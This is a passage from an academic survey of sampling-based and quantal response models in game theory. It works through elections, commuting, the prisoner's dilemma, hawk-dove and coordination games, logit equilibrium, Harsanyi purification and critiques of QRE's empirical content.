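Osborne and Rubinstein apply action sampling to elections, where Nash equilibrium predicts very little. A voter who knows how everyone else will vote also knows that her own vote matters only if the top candidates are tied or almost tied, so nearly any result can be an equilibrium.

In their model, a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate compete, and each voter asks two others how they will vote. Supporters of the centrist always vote for him. A supporter of the left votes for the centrist only if she meets one centrist voter and one right-wing voter, because those two candidates are then tied in her sample and she prefers the centrist. Otherwise she votes for the left. Supporters of the right follow the same rule with left and right swapped.

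If the left and the right have equally many supporters, the centrist wins when more than one seventh of the population supports him. At that threshold, all three candidates tie with a third of the votes each. A left-wing supporter meets one centrist voter and one right-wing voter with probability 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so 7/9 of the left's supporters vote for the left. Their votes make up a third of the total, so the left must have the support of 3/7 of the population. The same holds for the right, which leaves 1/7 for the centrist.

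The threshold rises to one fifth if centrists also vote strategically when their sample shows a tie between left and right. A centrist with no supporters gets no votes, but this result depends on the rule that voters follow. Osborne and Rubinstein mention another rule, in which a voter abandons her favourite only if he is the least popular candidate in her sample. Under that rule, a third of an evenly divided population can vote for a centrist whom nobody ranks first.

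They also let people abstain. With two candidates, a person votes only if the two people she samples would tie, either because they would vote for opposite candidates or because both would stay at home. Turnout is about 38 per cent if everyone supports the same candidate and 42 per cent if the population is evenly split.

The voters in this model act as though a tie between two acquaintances meant a tie in the whole election. Osborne and Rubinstein limit samples to two or three people partly because this assumption is harder to believe for larger samples. They also concede that people mostly talk to others who share their views, which the model's random samples don't reflect.

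### Players who use statistics

An action sampler who observes two commuters, both driving, concludes that everybody drives. A more careful person might treat two observations as weak evidence. Salant and Cherry (2020), in *Statistical Inference in Games*, allow for both with an "inference procedure", a rule that turns each sample into an estimate. The estimate is a probability distribution over the share of people who take the action. The only requirement is that, for a given sample size, seeing more people take the action shifts the estimate towards higher shares. Inference procedures include taking the sample at face value and updating a prior belief by Bayes' rule.

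Their main results concern a large population in which each person decides whether to do something, such as drive to work. Her benefit from driving lies between 0 and 1, and every value in this range is equally common. Her cost f(α) rises with the share α of people who drive. She samples k people, forms an estimate and drives if her benefit is at least the cost she expects. Let F(j/k) be the expected cost after seeing j drivers among k people. Of the people who see such a sample, a fraction F(j/k) stay at home. In equilibrium, the total share of people who stay at home is therefore

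1 − α = Σⱼ C(k, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵏ⁻ʲ F(j/k),

where the terms before F give the probability of seeing exactly j drivers. As α rises, the left side falls from 1 to 0 and the right side rises, so they meet exactly once. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every sample size and every inference procedure.

In Salant and Cherry's example, driving costs α⁴ when a share α of the population drives. A person who observes one commuter and assumes everyone does the same expects a cost of 1 if that commuter drives and 0 if not. She drives only when she expects a cost of 0, so α = 1 − α and half the population drives. The share who drive is about 0.60 with two observations and 0.64 with three, compared with 0.72 in Nash equilibrium.

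The shortfall arises because the cost is convex, meaning that it rises ever more steeply with traffic. When half the population drives, the true cost is 1/16, but people with one observation expect a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 1/2. Their estimates of the traffic are right on average, but their estimates of the cost are too high, because overestimating the traffic raises the expected cost more than underestimating it lowers the expected cost. Salant and Cherry prove that fewer people act than in Nash equilibrium whenever the cost is convex and the inference procedure is unbiased, meaning that the average of the estimate equals the share in the sample. Under further conditions, which rule out procedures that grow less certain with more data, the gap narrows as samples grow. If the cost rises ever more slowly, more people act than in Nash equilibrium.

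If the cost is linear, as many people drive as in Nash equilibrium. But some who would benefit a great deal from driving stay at home because they happened to sample drivers, and others who would benefit less drive instead. The comparison with Nash equilibrium does not cover people who update an ordinary prior belief by Bayes' rule, because the prior pulls their estimates away from the sample and makes the procedure biased.

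Salant and Cherry apply the model to a labour market in which workers decide whether to look for jobs and firms decide whether to advertise them. In one version, if shares α of workers and β of firms take part, they create μ√(αβ) jobs, where μ, a number below 1, measures how well the market matches the two sides. With correct expectations, a share μ of each side takes part and employment is μ². If instead each worker knows how many workers are searching but observes only one firm, and each firm likewise observes one worker, participation falls to μ² and employment to μ³, because a worker who sees a firm that is not advertising gives up. When μ is 0.8, employment is 0.51 instead of 0.64. A fall in μ to 0.7 then reduces employment by a third, compared with less than a quarter under correct expectations.

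*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) finds distortions of this kind in games with any number of actions. Players observe a sample and are then more likely, but not certain, to choose the actions that look better. When samples are large, they behave approximately like fully informed people in a game with slightly different payoffs. The adjusted payoffs favour actions whose estimated payoff varies more from sample to sample than that of the alternatives. Another adjustment reflects curved payoffs, as in the driving example.

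### When popular options produce more evidence

All these models fix the sample in advance. In *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (Gonçalves 2022), players instead keep collecting information about their opponents as long as it is worth the cost. As that cost approaches zero, the model provides a rationale for Nash equilibrium. *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice* (Danenberg and Spiegler 2025) keeps the total number of observations fixed but divides them among the options in proportion to their popularity. If 60 per cent of guests choose hotel B and the rest choose hotel A, a traveller who reads ten reviews finds six of B and four of A.

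Suppose that B is better by an amount t, and that each review reports a hotel's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The traveller compares the average reviews and ignores how many there are of each. If n is the total number of reviews, the share q of people who choose B satisfies

q = Φ(t√(nq(1 − q))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Because few people choose the worse hotel, it has few reviews. Their average is therefore unreliable and sometimes looks better than B's by luck. These lucky averages keep guests coming to the worse hotel.

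If t is 1 and each traveller reads 30 reviews, 92.5 per cent choose the better hotel, and on average only about two of the 30 reviews concern the worse one. If each traveller instead reads 15 reviews of each hotel, 99.7 per cent choose the better one. Mistakes disappear as n grows, but extremely slowly. Reading only reviews by people with similar tastes can make mistakes more common, at least when the difference between the hotels is small. Travellers who care most about quality rarely stay at the worse hotel, so a group of them has even fewer reviews of it.

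Danenberg and Spiegler also apply representative sampling to a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player 1 and costs the cooperator c. Using a normal approximation for the average payoffs, they find that a share Φ(c√n) of people defect, so some people cooperate however large n is. With equal samples of both actions, nobody cooperates once nc² exceeds 8. The difference is small, because above that threshold representative sampling predicts that less than a quarter of one per cent of people cooperate. The approximation is also poor when a sample contains only a few cooperators, and above the threshold it often contains none. The slow disappearance of mistakes in the hotel example is stronger evidence that popularity matters.

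Both results assume that people ignore how many observations lie behind an average. Danenberg and Spiegler cite experiments and a study of online ratings in which people gave too little weight to sample size. They also analyze people who take sample size into account, starting from a prior belief and trusting small samples less. Two identical options can then end up with shares of about 11 and 89 per cent. If both are better than people expect, people see enough evidence to recognize this for the popular option but discount the few good reports about the other. In this case, having few observations hurts the unpopular option, whereas it helps when people take averages at face value.

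## Would a population of samplers settle down, and would it cooperate?

In a sampling equilibrium, newcomers choose each action as often as people already play it. This definition leaves open whether a population that starts out of equilibrium would reach one. The question matters most in games with two equilibria, such as the exchange of books, where samplers may all keep their books or give some away. Sethi answered it by modelling Osborne and Rubinstein's story about newcomers as a process over time.

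### How the shares change

Suppose that in every short period a few people leave the population, whatever they play, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Each newcomer samples the current population and keeps the action that did best. An action's share then rises if newcomers choose it more often than people currently play it. When the periods become very short, the share α(a) of people who play a follows the equation

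dα(a)/dt = w(a, α) − α(a),

where w(a, α) is the probability that a newcomer chooses a, and one unit of time is the average length of a stay. The shares stop changing when the two terms on the right are equal for every action, which is the definition of an S(1) equilibrium. If newcomers try each action K times, the same equation leads to S(K) equilibria. If they observe other people's actions instead, it leads to the equilibria of action sampling.

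An equilibrium is locally stable if a population that starts close to it stays close and eventually converges to it. It is globally stable if the population converges to it from every starting point where each action has some players. It is unstable if some populations that start arbitrarily close to it move away.

In the first worked example of payoff sampling, a newcomer chooses *a* with probability 1 − *p*² when a share *p* of the population plays it. The share therefore changes at the rate 1 − *p*² − *p*, which is positive below 0.62 and negative above it, so the equilibrium at 0.62 is globally stable. If 20 per cent of people play *a* and a tenth of the population leaves, 96 per cent of the replacements choose *a*, and the share rises to about 28 per cent.

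### How generosity spreads

Most evolutionary models assume that an action spreads when it earns more on average than the alternatives, so strictly dominated actions die out. Sethi found that in a population of samplers, by contrast, the equilibrium in which everybody plays the dominant action can be unstable.

In the exchange of books, suppose that nearly everyone keeps both books and a small share ε give something away. When a newcomer tries keeping her books, she almost certainly meets another keeper and gets 2. If she meets a giver when she tries giving one book, she gets at least 4, and if she meets one when she tries giving two, she gets at least 3. Either meeting makes giving look better, so she becomes a giver with a probability of about 2ε, and the share of givers grows. Sethi simulated a population in which 98 per cent gave nothing at first. It moved quickly to the equilibrium in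 which people give books away, and he shows that this equilibrium is locally stable.

In Sethi's three-player game, a newcomer who tries the dominated action meets two people, and the action looks better if even one of them plays it too. The population converges to the equilibrium in which some people choose the dominated action, unless nobody chooses it at the start.

The same reasoning applies to groups of three or more who can contribute to a common fund. Each unit contributed returns β to every member, where β is less than 1, so contributing nothing is strictly dominant. But if a newcomer contributes and one companion contributes at least as much, she gets back at least 2β for each unit she gave. When β is above one half, she does better than she would in a group where nobody contributes, and contributions spread. Sethi points out that experiments on such games often find some contributions,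 and that altruism would explain them too.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player who tries each action once does better with cooperation only if that trial meets a cooperator and the trial of defection meets a defector. This happens with probability p(1 − p), where p is the share of cooperators, so p changes at the rate p(1 − p) − p = −p². Cooperation therefore dies out slowly from any starting share. If half the population cooperates at first, the share after t average stays is 1/(2 + t), which is still about 8 per cent after ten stays.

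With two trials of each action, the newcomer compares totals.

| Cooperators met in two trials | Total if she cooperated | Total if she defected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2p(1 − p) |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | p² |

Cooperation wins when it scores 6 and defection scores 5 or 2, which has probability p²(1 − p²), and when it scores 3 and defection scores 2, which has probability 2p(1 − p)³. When there are few cooperators, the sum of these probabilities is close to 2p, so cooperation spreads and universal defection is unstable. The sum equals p when p is about 0.28, and this equilibrium is globally stable. The average payoff there is about 1.56, compared with 1 when everybody defects.

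More trials do not help cooperation in this game. With K trials of each action, the newcomer earns 3 for each cooperator she meets while cooperating. While defecting, she earns a fixed total of K, plus 3 for each cooperator she meets. Cooperating therefore earns more only if she meets over K/3 more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. With three trials, a difference of one cooperator produces a tie, and if she breaks ties evenly, cooperation settles at about 14 per cent. With four or more trials, she needs a difference of at least two, which almost never happens when cooperators are rare, so a small group of them dies out.

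Arigapudi and colleagues prove a general result for payoff sampling in this game. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l, so g measures the temptation to defect and l the loss from trusting a defector. In the game above, g and l are both 0.5. If K is at least 2 and g and l are both below 1/(K − 1), exactly one equilibrium is globally stable. In that equilibrium, between 28 and 50 per cent of people cooperate, and the share rises with K.

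Under this condition, the newcomer chooses to cooperate whenever they met more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. When cooperators are rare, this happens with a probability of about Kp, so their share grows. The opposite result is equally likely, so this can happen at most half the time, which keeps cooperation below 50 per cent. The condition becomes harder to meet as K rises, and for any given payoffs everybody defects once K is large enough. By contrast, in the centipede game, where players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop, cooperation survives even with many trials.

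The loss l matters more than the temptation g. For K = 2 or 3, cooperation settles between 24 and 33 per cent if l is below 1/(K − 1), however large g is, and disappears if l is above that threshold. When few people cooperate, a newcomer who tries defecting rarely meets a cooperator, so she seldom learns how much she could gain by exploiting one.

Arigapudi and colleagues compare these predictions with Mengel's 2018 survey of 29 laboratory sessions in which strangers played the game once. On average 37 per cent cooperated. Cooperation fell as l rose and did not depend on g, whereas a model in which people make more errors when errors reduce their payoffs less predicts that cooperation falls as either l or g rises. The results for l and g favour sampling, but the levels of cooperation fit less well. The median l was 1, and when l is 1 or more, samplers who take two or three trials and break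 ties evenly all end up defecting, so the sampling model predicts no cooperation in at least half of the sessions.

### Hawks, doves and unequal samples

Two people bargaining over a house can each insist on a good price, like a hawk, or accept a worse one to close the deal, like a dove. In *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games*, two doves get 1 each, a hawk who meets a dove gets 1 + g and leaves the dove 1 − g, and two hawks get 0 because the deal may well fail. The value of g is between 0 and 1, and playing hawk is better when the share of hawks among opponents is below g. If buyers and sellers form separate populations, the usual evolutionary models lead from almost any starting point to an equilibrium where one side is all hawks and the other all doves, so bargaining never fails.

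Action samplers can end up elsewhere. Suppose g = 0.25, nearly all buyers are hawks, and nearly all sellers are doves. Three quarters of newcomers observe one person on the other side, and the rest observe two.

- A new buyer who sees one hawkish seller becomes a dove, because even one hawk in two is more than a quarter. Newcomers observe 1.25 people on average, so the share of new buyers who become doves is about 1.25 times the share of hawkish sellers.
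- A new seller who observes two buyers and sees one dove still sees 50 per cent hawks, and stays a dove. Only sellers who observe a single buyer respond to a rare dove, so the share of new sellers who become hawks is about 0.75 times the share of dovish buyers.

The product of the two factors is 0.94, which is below 1, so the exceptions on each side die out. If the better-informed quarter observes three people instead of two, the factors are 1.5 and 0.75, their product is 1.125, and the exceptions spread. The arrangement that avoided conflict then breaks down, and the population converges to a mix in which both sides have the same share of hawks and hawks regularly meet hawks.

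If all action samplers observe the same number of people, and at least two, they converge to one of the one-sided equilibria from almost every start. Payoff samplers can settle on a mix instead. If they all take the same number of trials K, with K below 20 and g above 1/K, a mix with equal shares of hawks on both sides is locally stable. In numerical tests of 360 combinations of g and sample sizes, action sampling led to the one-sided equilibria in 90 per cent of cases and payoff sampling in about half, though these percentages depend on the combinations chosen. Two earlier experiments also ended with one side hawkish and the other dovish, but participants saw the exact current payoff of each action on a screen, so they did not need to sample.

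### Games where players want to match

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, find that differences in sample size can also prevent people from coordinating when everyone would gain by doing so. Suppose that two players get 3 each if both play a, 1 each if both play b, and 0 if they differ. Action a is then the better choice if at least a quarter of people play it. If every newcomer observes two people, she plays a when at least one of them does. When a share p of people play a, this happens with probability p(2 − p), which is more than p, so a takes over. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics*, show more generally that if everyone observes K people, and an action is the only best reply whenever at least 1/K of people play it, then everybody ends up playing that action from almost any start.

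Suppose that 55 per cent of newcomers observe two people, the others know the true shares, and fewer than a quarter of the population plays a at the start. Those who know the true shares choose b. The rest choose a often enough for it to persist, and its share p settles at about 18 per cent, where 0.55p(2 − p) = p. Roughly three pairs in ten then fail to match.

The people with small samples would do better if they knew more. The paper suggests that small samples persist because inexperienced people keep arriving, as first-time buyers do in the housing market, and because people tend to trust small samples too much.

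Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Games: Stability of Pure Equilibria*, study action samplers who estimate the population's behaviour from their sample and choose a best reply to the estimate. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who alone changes action does worse. If the estimates are right on average, a population playing such an equilibrium stays there unless disturbed, but the equilibrium may be unstable. In games where a team does only as well as its weakest member, their stability tests agree with experiments on the effects of team size and the cost of effort.

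Whether slacking spreads can depend on team size. Suppose that effort costs half of what it brings in when the whole team works, and that it brings in nothing if anyone slacks. A newcomer who observes five people and sees one slacker estimates that each teammate works with probability 0.8. Effort is then worth its cost if she has one teammate, but if she has nine, the chance that all of them work is about 13 per cent, so she slacks too. When slackers are rare, a newcomer's chance of seeing one is about five times their share of the population, so slacking spreads in the large team, while in pairs it dies out.

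In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Let both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if neither does. A lone cooperator gets S, which is below 0, and her partner gets T, which is between 0 and 1. A player who tries each action once prefers cooperation exactly when she meets a cooperator while trying it. This happens with probability p, the share of cooperators in the population, so that share stays constant.

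Das Bairagya and Chakraborty set T below S, arguing that people would rather be cheated than get a reputation as cheats. Letting a partner down is then the worst outcome, so cooperation also wins when the trial of cooperation met a defector and the trial of defection met a cooperator. Cooperation now wins with probability p + p(1 − p), and it takes over from any start with some cooperators. By contrast, someone who maximises her expected payoff cooperates only if she thinks her partner is likely enough to cooperate, and two such players who both think it too unlikely settle on defection.

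Das Bairagya and Chakraborty then let the two types compete. Averaging over all initial beliefs, they calculate that maximisers can never invade a population of one-trial samplers, while samplers can invade a population of maximisers over most of the range of S and T. Samplers who try each action twice can also get stuck in defection. One-trial samplers have an advantage because their procedure happens to lead to the best outcome in this game. With ordinary stag hunt payoffs, one trial would not make cooperation spread at all. The model also assumes that beliefs settle before the numbers of each type change, and that players know each other's type and the payoffs, which is a strong assumption for people who choose by trial and error.

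### What cooperation among samplers depends on

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives only if enough newcomers rely on independent trials. If a quarter of them read the payoff table and defect, while the others take two trials of each action, cooperation settles at about 16 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when all newcomers use trials. If half of them defect this way, cooperation dies out.

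Samplers would also do badly in competition with players who always defect, who earn about 1.85 on average at 28 per cent cooperation, while a typical sampler earns 1.56. If people copied the more successful, or if the more successful had more offspring, players who always defect would replace the samplers.

The newcomer also stops learning once she has chosen. A cooperator in this population gets about 0.85 per game, less than the 1 she would get by defecting, even against a defector. If she kept a running average, she would eventually switch. Arigapudi and colleagues mention a variant by Aldo Rustichini, in which each player tries every action once and then always chooses the one with the highest average so far. Cooperation among such players would need a steady supply of newcomers who had not yet seen cooperation do badly.

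The equation for the changing shares also relies on random matching. Someone who defects against a stranger never faces the consequences, but a neighbour or a business partner may respond the next day. When she deals with the same people again, the results of her trials depend on what she did in earlier ones, and the equation no longer describes what she learns.

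## What if players choose with errors, or have payoffs that others cannot see?

A sampler makes mistakes because a few trials can mislead her. A player could also know how well each action does on average and still not always choose the best one. Economists have modelled this in two closely related ways. In one, players make errors, but less often when an error would lower their payoff more. In the other, each player does what is best for her, but others cannot see part of her payoff, so her choices look random to them.

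### Choosing better actions more often

In psychology experiments, people asked which of two lights is brighter seldom go wrong if the difference is large and answer almost at random if it is tiny. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces economic models of noisy choice back to experiments of this kind. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength. In a game, the strength of an action is its expected payoff.

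In one game, action a pays 2 against a and 4 against b, while action b pays 3 against a and 1 against b. If a share p of the population plays a, then a earns 4 − 2p on average and b earns 1 + 2p. These add up to 5, so a player who follows Luce's rule chooses a with probability (4 − 2p)/5. In equilibrium this equals p, so p = 4/7, or about 0.57.

Rubinstein applies Luce's rule to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Players cooperate with probability 1/4 in one equilibrium and never in the other. Nobody cooperates in the second because cooperation then earns 0, and the rule gives an option that earns 0 no chance of being chosen. If every payoff rises by the same amount, the equilibrium without cooperation disappears, and the probability of cooperation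 in the remaining one approaches 1/2 as the amount grows. The same change would not affect a Nash equilibrium. The numbers in Luce's rule therefore cannot be von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs, which represent the same preferences when a constant is added to all of them. Rubinstein uses the rule only to show that equilibrium analysis works with other theories of choice.

Two later versions add a parameter θ that measures how sharply players respond to payoffs. Hsiao-Chi Chen, James Friedman and Jacques-François Thisse (1997) set the ratio of two actions' probabilities equal to the ratio of their expected payoffs raised to the power θ. Players choose at random when θ is 0, follow Luce's rule when it is 1 and come close to best replies when it is large. In the game above, θ = 2 gives an equilibrium of about 0.61.

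Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, required only that the probability of an action never fall as its expected payoff rises. In the version that Osborne and Rubinstein describe, the difference between two actions' probabilities is θ times the difference between their expected payoffs, as long as players use both. In this game, p − (1 − p) = θ(3 − 4p), so p = (1 + 3θ)/(2 + 4θ). The share of a rises from 0.5 when θ is 0 towards the Nash value of 0.75 as θ grows. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change p, because only payoff differences matter.

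### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, gave the idea its standard form. Each player calculates the expected payoff of every action, a random shock raises or lowers each one, and she picks the action with the highest total. Her probabilities of choosing each action are her quantal response, named after the statistical term for choices between separate options. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players calculate their expected payoffs using the probabilities with which the others actually choose.

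The usual version is the logit. If actions a and b have expected payoffs U(a) and U(b), a player chooses a with probability

e^(λU(a)) / (e^(λU(a)) + e^(λU(b))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(U(a) − U(b)))).

The number λ is her precision. With more actions, the denominator has one term for each action. In the example, U(a) − U(b) is 3 − 4p, so the equilibrium share of a satisfies p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(3 − 4p))). The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution for each λ.

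| Precision λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing a | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The share p of the population that plays a stays below 0.75 at every finite precision. At 0.75 the two actions pay the same, so a logit player would choose each half the time. More than half the population plays a only if a pays more, which requires p to be below 0.75.

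In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Logit players therefore cooperate with probability 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 27 per cent when λ is 1 and never exceeds one half. Players who try each action once never cooperate in equilibrium.

Errors can also reinforce one another, because each player responds to the errors she expects from others. Goeree and colleagues point to the traveller's dilemma, where two people name amounts and whoever names the lower one wins a small reward. In some versions, the Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible amount, while the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability on amounts near the highest.

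Every game with finitely many actions has a QRE. As the errors vanish, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games this process selects one of them. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), they extended the idea to games with several moves.

Logit players' choices, like samplers', can change when a modeller lists copies of the same action. In Osborne and Rubinstein's game with copies of the first action, the last action's share among logit players with λ = 1 falls from 1/2 with one copy to 0.41 with two and 0.23 with ten, somewhat less than it falls among samplers. The share falls because each copy gets its own shock, which gives the first action another chance to look best. Independent shocks are hard to defend here, because a person who misjudges one lane of a highway will probably misjudge the lane beside it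 in the same way.

### Telling errors from sampling

In the game with payoffs 2, 4, 3 and 1, logit players with λ = 1 and players who try each action once both choose action a about 62 per cent of the time. An experimenter who saw only this game could not tell the two kinds of player apart. She could do so by adding the bonus described earlier, which raises a player's payoff by 10 whenever the opponent plays b.

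| | Original game | 10 added when the opponent plays b | 10 added to every payoff | Every payoff multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Logit QRE, λ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Luce's rule | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| One trial of each action, S(1) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The bonus raises the expected payoffs of both actions equally, so it cancels out when a logit player compares them, but a sampler credits it to whichever action she was trying. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 does not change how samplers behave, but it makes logit players with λ = 1 behave as if λ were 10.

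The test works only if players respond to payoffs the same way before and after the change. If a researcher could choose a new λ for the second game, she could fit 0.50 by setting λ to 0. Errors may also grow with the amounts at stake. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent mistake is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices did not become less noisy as the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. In that experiment, Chen, Friedman and Thisse's power rule fitted better than the logit.

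A small bonus avoids most of this difficulty. Any bonus above 1 moves the samplers to 0.50, because a trial of b against b then gives a higher payoff than a trial of a against a. A bonus of 2 moves players who follow Luce's rule only from 0.57 to 0.56.

### Payoffs that others cannot see

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, 75 per cent of the population plays a and both actions give the same payoff, so no player has a reason to choose a with probability 0.75 in particular. In 1973 John Harsanyi addressed this problem by supposing that players know a little more about their own payoffs than others do.

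His model is a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information, called her type, that may affect the payoffs. Everyone knows how likely each type is. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for each of a player's possible types. A Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these strategies. Each type's action maximises her expected payoff, given the others' strategies and the probabilities of their types.

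Suppose that each player in the example gets a private bonus whenever she plays a. The bonus is different for each player, independent of the others' and equally likely to be anywhere between −e and e. A negative bonus is a small dislike of a. She plays a if the bonus is greater than −(3 − 4p), where p is the probability that her opponent plays a. The calculation has three steps:

1. The bonus exceeds −(3 − 4p) with probability (e + 3 − 4p)/(2e).
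2. In equilibrium this probability is p, because her opponent follows the same rule.
3. Solving for p gives p = (3 + e)/(4 + 2e).

If e is 1, p is 2/3, and a player chooses a whenever her bonus is above −1/3. If e is 0.1, p is about 0.74. As e approaches 0, p approaches 0.75, although no player ever chooses at random. Each player strictly prefers the action she takes, except for the rare type whose bonus is exactly at the threshold. Game theorists call this the purification of a mixed strategy.

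The formula is also equivalent to Rosenthal's rule, since setting θ = 1/e turns (1 + 3θ)/(2 + 4θ) into (3 + e)/(4 + 2e). So a population of players who always do what is best for them, with private bonuses spread evenly over a range, makes each choice as often as a population that errs in Rosenthal's way.

The logit arises in the same way from a different distribution of bonuses. Each action's bonus is an independent shock divided by λ, and the shocks follow the extreme-value distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). D is the expected advantage of a over b.

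- If a's shock is x, then a wins when b's shock is below x + λD, which has probability exp(−e^(−x−λD)).
- The density of a's shock at x is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). Multiplying the two and substituting t = e^(−x) turns the average over all x into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−λD))) from t = 0 to infinity.
- That integral is 1/(1 + e^(−λD)), which is the logit formula.

A logit QRE is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium of a game in which each player sees only her own payoff shocks, the shocks are independent across players, and everyone knows the ordinary payoffs and the distribution of the shocks. McKelvey and Palfrey kept the shocks to describe behaviour, whereas Harsanyi had let them shrink to zero to justify the mixed equilibrium.

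### Error or taste?

The shocks in a QRE can be mistakes in judging payoffs, or real parts of a player's payoff that the modeller has left out, such as envy, altruism or a liking for one of the actions. The predicted choices are the same, but the consequences for the players differ. When λ is 1 in the example, the expected payoff from a is about half a point higher than from b, and 38 per cent of people choose b. If they do so by mistake, each loses about half a point on average and would gain by switching to a. If they choose b because of a private preference, that preference is worth more to them than the half point, and switching would make them worse off.

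Data on how often a population chooses each action cannot show whether players make errors or have payoffs that others cannot see. Watching the same person face the same choice several times helps, because a lasting taste should lead to the same action each time, while errors of perception should vary. This evidence is not conclusive, since a person's payoffs may also vary with mood.

Osborne and Rubinstein see a difficulty in rules such as Rosenthal's and Luce's. A player who wants the highest payoff, and knows which action gives it, should choose that action, however small the difference. If the size of the difference affects how often she chooses it, the payoffs must represent more than what she prefers. But a sampler always picks what she prefers among the results she has seen. Private shocks remove the difficulty for the logit and for Rosenthal's linear rule, because each player maximises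 her payoff once the shock is included.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, note that private shocks added to payoffs cannot produce Luce's rule. Raising every payoff by 10 would not change the choices of someone who adds a shock to each payoff and picks the highest total, but it would change the choices of someone who follows Luce's rule. The shocks have to multiply the payoffs. Suppose a player picks the action with the highest value of payoff^θ times a shock. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so with a suitable distribution of shocks she follows the logit formula with the logarithm of each payoff in place of the payoff. This is Chen, Friedman and Thisse's rule.

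### Can random shocks explain any behaviour?

By the 2000s, many papers had reported that QRE fitted the results of laboratory games much better than Nash equilibrium did. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that without further assumptions, a good fit in a single game is no evidence for QRE. For any pattern of behaviour in which players use every action at least sometimes, there are shocks with an average of zero that make the pattern a QRE.

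Suppose that 90 per cent of people play a in the example. At that share, the payoff is 2.2 from a and 2.8 from b, so most people choose the worse action. Now suppose that each person's payoff from a has a shock of +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, which averages 0, and that b has no shock. Nine people in ten see a payoff of 3.2 from a and choose it, while the tenth sees −6.8 and chooses b. The share playing a is therefore still 90 per cent, so this is a QRE, although the Nash share is 0.75.

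The shocks in this example are independent but have different distributions. Requiring them to have the same distribution does not solve the problem. Suppose b's shock is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, and a's shock is 1 higher than b's, or 9 lower if adding 1 would take it above 5. Both shocks are then evenly spread over the same range, but a's is higher by 1 nine times out of ten, so 90 per cent of people choose a again.

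Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied to an earlier draft of this argument by restricting how people respond instead of the shocks themselves. In a regular QRE, responses meet four conditions:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- An action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

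The last condition excludes both of the examples with 90 per cent. In the game itself, it requires p to be above 1/2 when a pays more, which happens only when p is below 3/4, so every symmetric regular QRE lies between 0.50 and 0.75. All four conditions hold if the shocks can take any value and swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as it does when the shocks are independent and have the same distribution.

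Goeree and colleagues get a sharper restriction by changing one payoff in matching pennies. The row player chooses up or down, and the column player chooses left or right. The row player wins 1 if the choices are up and left or down and right, and loses 1 otherwise, while the column player gets the reverse. They then raise only the row player's prize for up and left, from 1 to 9. In the Nash equilibrium she still plays up half the time, because her mix has to keep the column player indifferent, and the column player plays left only 1/6 of the time. In any regular QRE she plays up more than half the time, and the column player plays left between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. These ranges cover only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities. Regular QRE also requires her to play up more often as the prize rises further, which is what people do in experiments.

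A single game can even be enough to distinguish a regular QRE from payoff sampling. Suppose a still pays 2 against a and 4 against b, but b now pays 3.9 against a and 1.9 against b. The order of the four payoffs is the same as before, so players who try each action once still choose a with probability 0.62. At that share, b earns about 3.14 on average and a only 2.76, even though a is more popular. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, players now choose a with probability 0.525, and in every symmetric regular QRE that probability is between 0.50 and 0.525.

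Goeree and colleagues (2018) call the objection irrelevant because almost everyone who applies QRE assumes independent and identically distributed shocks. That assumption does restrict behaviour, but only slightly in some games. They acknowledge that it allows any rate of cooperation below one half in a prisoner's dilemma. The assumption can also be wrong, since Haile and colleagues note that larger payoffs may come with larger shocks and similar actions with similar ones. A good fit therefore supports QRE together with an assumption about shocks, and a bad fit may mean that either is wrong.

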